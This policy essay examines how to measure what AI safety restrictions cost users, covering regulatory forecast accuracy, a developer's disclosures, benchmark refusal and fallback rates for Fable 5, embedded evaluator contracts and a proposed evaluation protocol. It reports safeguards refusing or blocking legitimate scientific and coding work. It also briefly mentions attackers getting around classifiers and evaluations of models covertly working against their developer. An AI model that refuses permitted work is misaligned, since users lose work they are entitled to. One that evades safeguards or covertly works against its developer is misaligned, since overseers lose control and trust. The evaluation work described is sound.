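Environmental and workplace regulation offers a longer record of cost forecasts that can be checked. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts of individual rules' costs with later assessments. Their results for total costs supported the conventional wisdom that forecasts are usually too high. In the 1999 working paper that preceded it, the forecast was too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for six, with the other seven in neither group. Overestimates were therefore twice as common as underestimates, but just short of a majority.

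Harrington and colleagues studied rules from the two main US agencies for the environment and workplace safety, and found an explanation other than industry exaggeration. Forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasters were more often wrong about how much pollution a rule would remove, because they misjudged what companies would have done anyway or how many would comply. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each, but 20 have already installed the equipment and ten ignore the rule. The actual total is $70 million, so the $100 million forecast was 43 percent too high even though its cost per factory was exactly right. The agency also overestimated the rule's benefits.

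By contrast, forecasts of unit costs were consistently too high for rules that relied on economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Much of the error came from innovations that nobody had anticipated when the agency issued the rule.

Later work found the same tendency. By 2011, researchers had carried out at least ten surveys of such comparisons, and in every one, most forecasts were too high. However, the average ratio of forecast to actual cost can exaggerate the pattern. If one forecast is double the actual cost and another is half, the errors are proportionally equal, yet the ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25.

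The underlying data are also thinner than the number of surveys suggests. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton examined studies of 13 major US Environmental Protection Agency rules. Most of the studies looked at how companies had complied, and only a few provided insight into the total cost. All had data limitations, and the reviewers generally learned more when detailed records from individual plants were available.

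Developers and users adapt to AI restrictions, which is the best reason to expect the same bias in developers' cost figures. Anthropic replaced its broad biology classifier with a narrower one after 59 days, and some users of restricted models build workarounds. A forecast that extended the first week's losses over a year would have been too high for many users.

But unlike factory waste filters, restrictions on AI face opponents who adapt. Attackers look for gaps in a classifier, and closing one in July meant blocking more harmless coding requests. The value of a withheld ability can also grow as models improve. Both effects could make a forecast too low.

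Regulators produced many of the forecasts in these studies, so the studies do not measure how far companies exaggerate when they lobby. A factory's accounts also show what it spent on compliance, but no accounts show the cost of an experiment that a biologist never ran because a model was restricted. The studies therefore justify some scepticism about high forecasts from developers that oppose a rule, but they don't show by what percentage to reduce those forecasts.

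### Tracing a disputed figure

Some disputes about the cost of AI laws are about what a figure was meant to cover. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the European Union's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies had worked on the study for the European Commission that such estimates drew on. They objected that critics were applying the study's added cost of 17 percent to all spending on AI. In the study, it applied only to systems the law classed as high-risk, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. If a tenth of spending went on high-risk systems, applying the 17 percent to all systems would by itself make the total ten times too high.

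The party that commissions an estimate can also shape it by deciding what to ask, and someone who sees only the total won't know what it covers or what it was meant for. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* examined a widely quoted figure by the economists Crain and Crain for the cost of all US federal regulation. Crain and Crain gave no figures for benefits, even where the information was readily available, because the government's small-business advocacy office, which commissioned the estimate, had not asked for them. They also said that their report wasn't meant to help lawmakers choose the right level of regulation. The analysis questions whether the estimate should have included tax paperwork, which the White House budget office leaves out of its own reports on regulatory costs.

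### The case for trusting developers

Developers have the best data on what restrictions cost, but their figures may be biased because they have reputations to protect and pay part of the cost of any restriction they choose. Outsiders who dismiss those figures often have nothing better to use.

Anthropic's rule of keeping 30 days of Fable and Mythos traffic supports this view. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes the company's warning that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The warning was awkward for Anthropic to publish about its own product, and it proved correct. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a replacement worked out with more than 100 customers, and exempted eligible customers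 in the meantime. Under the new system, which began rolling out on 23 November, businesses can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans it for signs of attacks.

The company correctly predicted that customers would object, and it worked to reduce the cost. But the phrase "real risks" doesn't give the size of that cost. Anthropic has the best data on this, because it knows, or could find out from its sales staff, which customers turned Fable down over the rule and how much they had been spending. Outsiders can use that data only if Anthropic publishes it.

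The other two arguments have similar gaps. Concern for its reputation discourages a developer only from making claims that someone can show to be false, and few outsiders could have tested the 0.03 percent figure. A developer also bears only the losses that reduce its revenue, not those of customers who stay and put up with a worse product.

### How far different statements bind a company

The penalty for a false statement depends on where the company makes it. The table outlines the position in the United States.

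| Statement | What can follow if it is false | Weakness as evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Regulators or customers can sue over misleading factual claims | Vague praise and well-chosen testimonials carry little legal risk |
| System card | Mostly criticism and a correction | The developer chooses the tests and can revise the text |
| Voluntary safety policy | Mostly criticism | The developer can change the policy |
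| Testimony to Congress | Prosecution for a knowing lie | Forecasts and opinions are hard to prove false |
| Registration statement for selling shares | Investors can sue the company without proving intent | Warnings rarely give amounts |

The log in the June system card shows how easily a developer can correct a published claim. Anthropic rewrote the passage on hidden safeguards and changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the card. It also withdrew its description of a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. Public corrections are a good habit, but they mean that a number quoted on launch day may be revised within the month.

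Voluntary policies can change more fundamentally. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released its first model at the third level in 2025 without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. The company said its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

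Securities filings carry the strongest penalties. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talking about catastrophic risk had long been cheap for Anthropic and had helped its brand, whereas the risk factors in a prospectus are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy shares. The company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and went public in November. According to press reports and close readings, the filing includes several statements about safeguards:

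- Anthropic's safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept fewer limits, according to a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.
- The company can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Attackers may get around its classifiers, and someone may switch them off by accident (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises these warnings).
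- If Anthropic discovers an ability only after release, it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense", a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.
- Security concerns led the company to delay training a powerful new model, The Indian Express reports.

The first statement is close to an admission of an alignment tax, but none of the statements gives an amount. Wording such as "could slow" would be accurate whether the safeguards delayed the next model by a day or a year. The last item is better evidence because the company reports something it did, and a delay costs money.

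The law also encourages companies to list more risks than they expect to face. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, but seldom over a listed risk that never materialised. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Readers can therefore infer little about a safeguard's cost from its inclusion among the risk factors.

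Selling shares also creates the opposite pressure. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, investors got a long list of what might go wrong but little indication of how much revenue the company would give up to prevent it.

### Judging a published figure

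Several signs help a reader decide how far to trust a developer's figure.

- The figure works against the developer's interest in the setting where it appears. Anthropic's warning that customers would dislike the data-retention rule deserves more weight than its assurance that few sessions involve a fallback.
- Someone outside the company could have noticed a mistake. Users can count visible fallbacks in their own work, but they could not have counted the hidden interventions.
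- The developer states what it counted, over what period, and compared with what. A fall of 60 percent from an unstated level fails this test, and so does a loss of "low hundreds of millions" with no method attached.
- The people most affected are still in the data. An average taken after biologists have left describes only the users who stayed.
- The developer keeps reporting the same measure after it gets worse. A change of unit, or a percentage that disappears from a revised document, is a reason to ask for the missing number.
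- A later measurement follows the forecast. Anthropic estimated the 0.03 percent before Fable had any public traffic, and a count from the first month of use would have been worth more, even if it had turned out ten times higher.

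## Outside measurement that would be credible

Several organisations ran their own tests of Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026. None of them had Mythos to compare it with, so they could measure how often the safeguards took effect but not how much worse they made the answers.

### The tests of June and July 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which had early access, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests. Most of the affected tasks were science questions. On GDPval-AA, which imitates professional work, it found a rate of only 2 percent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It also reports that Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks co-led by the University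 of California, Berkeley, and partly funded by Snorkel AI. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 200 security-related coding tasks, and none were blocked.

| Test | Tasks affected | How the tester scored them |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | About 8% | Opus 4.8's answer counted |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9% | Opus 4.8's answer counted |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 9% | Opus 4.8's answer counted |
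| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% | Opus 4.8's answer counted |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% | Two scores, one counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Separate scores for affected and unaffected tasks, and a combined one |
| Endor Labs' security-related coding | 0% | Nothing to score |

The results in this table vary enough that someone could choose a test to make the safeguards look either harmless or ruinous. The choice of average matters as much. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but moved it from second place to 94th on graduate-level science questions.

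Agents' Last Exam reports a pass rate of 22.8 percent on tasks Fable did alone, 17.6 percent on tasks Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0 percent overall. These rates imply that Opus took over about 15 percent of the tasks, which doesn't fit the refusal rate of 35 percent. The 15 and 35 percent figures may be based on different units. The 5.2-point gap between the pass rates for Fable alone and for Opus doesn't measure the loss from the safeguards, because the tasks that triggered them may have been harder for any model.

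Some testers couldn't readily tell which model they had measured. When Fable fell back to Opus, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, and the answer gave no sign of it. A tester who didn't search the logs would have published results from a mixture of Fable and Opus as Fable's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning with private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because it requires providers to keep none of its data, and Anthropic insisted on keeping Fable traffic for 30 days.

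The best outside evidence came in July, when Fable returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the new results with those from June. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, Fable's score fell from about 65.5 to 54.8 percent. It fell only 2 points on tasks that involved connecting systems, but from 69.7 to 50.3 percent on tasks that involved diagnosing a fault from a running system's records. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 percent on the whole test, so the tighter safeguards removed about half of Fable's lead. paddo reports that another tester, BridgeBench, established within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

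Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) also includes a useful check, in which Fable solved 246 of 480 tasks in law, banking and consulting in June and 243 in July. A general decline in the model should have shown up in these results too. The comparison still measures only the effect of tightening the safeguards, because the June version already had some.

### What a credible estimate needs

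An outside estimate would need six things, and the tests so far show what goes wrong without most of them.

- Access to both versions of the model. LatchBio, which tests models on biological research, ran Fable 5.1 in September and got answers to only seven of 100 tasks on one drug-development test. It could not put a number on Fable's advantage over Opus 5, since the answered tasks differed in difficulty from the rest. Giving outsiders several versions has a precedent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI states that outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.
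- Tasks drawn from real use, run in the software that people really use. Otherwise the trigger rate can be anything from zero to 100 percent. On one LatchBio test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8 percent in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code generally had the higher rate, so no fixed correction would work.
- Outcomes and scoring rules fixed in advance. A tester who chooses between Vals AI's two science scores after seeing them can report almost any loss. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports state the claim under test, the safeguards in place and the number of samples that refusals compromised.
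- Records of every intervention, including those that a classifier would have made if it had been allowed to act. These prevent the confusion over which model answered, and they identify the cases in which the two versions differ.
- Freedom to publish. If a developer can stop an unflattering report, the published ones will make its restrictions look cheaper than they are, even when every tester is honest.
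- Funding that doesn't depend on the answer. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer. A company that sells biology or security software may have its own reasons to find safeguards too strict or too loose.

The third requirement should cover safety as well as usefulness, because without a fixed safety target a tester would count carelessly loosening a classifier as pure gain. Canale warns that even with a fixed target, a tester could still miss lost capability because of the choice of test suite.

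### Existing arrangements

Since September, both Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic has gone further by giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems about equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

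OpenAI announced four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access two months earlier, but several researchers told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls well short of that. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

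| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, fixed categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model behaviour, alignment and safeguards | More limited rights than METR's |
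| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | As for all four, OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
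| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes findings |

METR's right to criticise redactions is a valuable protection. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But it can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact some other way, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

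These terms came out of hard bargaining. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, and that some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

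The OpenAI engagements are also short. Apollo has six people there for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. A four-month visit could include a benchmark comparison but would be too short to see whether a customer renews an annual contract. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the teams.

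None of these arrangements includes what users lose from restrictions in its stated scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and every report in METR's *Updates* from 2026 about a developer's models or systems concerns capabilities or risks. METR came closest in November, when it found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding required internal benchmark scores and interviews about how much AI helps researchers. METR wanted this evidence because faster development could be more dangerous, but it is also evidence of usefulness.

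Accenture might be better placed to study usefulness. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points to the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and says that embedded evaluators can inform the public about benefits as well as risks. Accenture's independence is less clear, because it earns money by helping clients adopt AI, and Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Goodfire's independence is also in doubt. Mowshowitz thinks its engagement looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

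Government institutes don't depend on fees from developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the US and UK institutes' work on cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and the strength of safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT's agent and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. Staff who do this work could also judge which blocked requests were really dangerous. But governments have their own interests, and the US government had Fable withdrawn in June, so an institute would need a rule that officials can't withhold its results.

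Members of trusted access programmes could measure the alignment tax because they can use Mythos and Fable on the same work, but the programmes don't measure anything at present. In September, paddo reported that the life-sciences programme had enrolled its first participants and that the security programme did not yet offer Mythos 5.1. According to one Hacker News commenter, the security programme lifts safeguards for a whole organisation at a time. If so, a study would have to compare organisations or ask some employees to use Fable voluntarily.

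### A protocol in five steps

The study could start with paired benchmark runs, because they are quick and involve no users. The evaluator would choose the tasks, keep them private and run them on Fable and Mythos in the same harness. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the average cost of an Intelligence Index task on Fable 5, with fallback, at $2.75. At that price, 1,000 tasks with five attempts on each version would cost $27,500. Long tasks cost far more. Vals AI spent $1,481 running Fable 5.1 on five AI research tasks, so 100 such tasks on both versions might cost about $60,000. The results should also include the price of fallbacks, because customers pay for rerouted requests, as The Decoder notes. If the developer refuses to supply the unrestricted version, the evaluator could do what Mercor did and repeat its tests whenever the safeguards change, which requires no permission.

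The second step replaces invented tasks with real ones. The evaluator would draw a random sample of requests that the classifier stopped and a smaller sample of requests it let through. A cleared specialist would first set aside the dangerous ones, and their share would be a useful result too. The developer's computers would then run the rest on both versions of the model, and graders from the relevant profession would compare each pair of answers without knowing which version wrote which. If two graders each spent 15 minutes per pair on 2,000 pairs, at $100 an hour, grading would cost $100,000.

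People should do this grading where possible. When researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they found significantly worse than their own. For a fair replay, the sample must also preserve the user's files as they stood at the moment of refusal, because in LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after Fable had begun the analysis, typically after four commands.

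This step depends on customer data, which even METR can't see at Anthropic, so a developer could refuse and cite its privacy promises. A large customer might instead be able to give an evaluator a sample of its own requests, if its contracts allowed it, because Anthropic's newer terms let businesses store their own 30 days of Fable traffic.

In the third step, an outside evaluator supervises a randomised experiment. A waiting list for trusted access would be a convenient place to run it. Suppose 200 organisations have passed the checks and the developer can admit 100 each quarter. The evaluator would draw lots for the order of admission, then compare the two groups' finished work and spending for three months. The lottery wouldn't delay access on average, because half of the organisations had to wait anyway. For people who would never qualify for Mythos, the evaluator could supervise a comparison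 of a broad classifier with a narrow one.

Supervision means that the evaluator does the random assignment, holds the list of outcomes and receives the data at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't quietly end the experiment if it dislikes an early result. Two evaluators for six months might cost $300,000. This is the step a developer is most likely to refuse, because the results could include spending and cancellations that it doesn't want investors or rivals to see.

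In the fourth step, the evaluator would estimate what the missing ability is worth in money. Each participant with access to Mythos would state the smallest payment they would accept to use only Fable for a month. The evaluator would then draw a random amount between zero and $1,000. If the amount was at least as high as the participant's figure, they would receive the amount drawn and give up Mythos for the month. Otherwise, nothing would change. Participants do best by giving an honest figure, because exaggerating can't raise the payment and can lose them a deal they would have liked.

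Someone who would accept $400 has a 60 percent chance of a deal, at an average payment of $700, so the expected cost is $420 per person, or $126,000 for 300 such people. This step would measure annoyance and distrust, which the other steps mostly miss. In a company, the person responsible for the team's budget should name the figure, because an employee may care little about a delay that loses the employer a contract. The developer doesn't have to do anything for this step, though it could forbid its customers from taking part.

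Last, the evaluator publishes a range for the loss in each profession. The low end for virologists might assume that they recover as much of the loss as possible with other tools, and the high end that they recover nothing. The report should state the assumptions behind both ends and the number of people studied, and merge any group so small that readers could identify a member. This step takes only the analysts' time. A developer can block publication if its contract gives it approval rights, and can still damage the report with redactions if it doesn't.

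The five steps would cost a little over $600,000, excluding the time of the analysts and the developer's own staff. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Outsiders acting alone can do only the Mercor version of the first step. With willing customers, they could also do the fourth step and perhaps part of the second.

### Objections

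Developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. That argument is fair for research methods, but estimating how much a safeguard hinders biologists requires no information about a model's architecture or training. The estimate could reveal how many biologists are customers and how many have left, but the evaluator could publish percentages instead of counts, after a delay of perhaps six months.

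Some precautions against leaks would make the measurement worse. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to run the same test on Fable and on OpenAI's models. Customers choosing between the two would probably want that comparison most.

The second objection is that the unrestricted version is dangerous in the wrong hands, and outside evaluators are vulnerable to theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the protocol doesn't require Mythos to leave the developer's machines. The developer can run the tasks there, and the evaluator can check a random sample to confirm the scores are genuine. Where even a harmless-looking answer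 might help someone build a weapon, the study can leave out the unrestricted model and compare a broad classifier with a narrow one.

Removing names from requests isn't enough to protect privacy, because the text can still reveal an unreleased drug or a client's legal strategy. The evaluator should ask for consent, keep the requests on the developer's systems and let companies withdraw any of their own. But the people with the most sensitive work will decline most often, and they may also be among those the safeguards block most. The report should therefore give the share of people in each profession who declined. If 70 percent of biologists did, readers would know to distrust the figure for that profession.

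Finally, developers will optimize for whatever the evaluator publishes. If Anthropic knew the tasks, it could train its classifiers to allow them, and the measured tax would fall while users noticed no difference. Using a new sample of real requests each time makes this much harder, and the evaluator can publish its method without the requests. Repeating the study also addresses the complaint in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that any score taken with the classifiers on describes a system that keeps changing. Each result needs a date and the version of the safeguards.

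A developer could still lower the alignment tax on a fresh sample by loosening its classifiers for everyone. To catch this, the evaluator should test the same classifiers on dangerous requests and not report a lower tax if they miss more of these requests than before. Publishing the exact share they miss might help attackers, so the public report could state only whether the classifiers met a level the evaluator set in advance.
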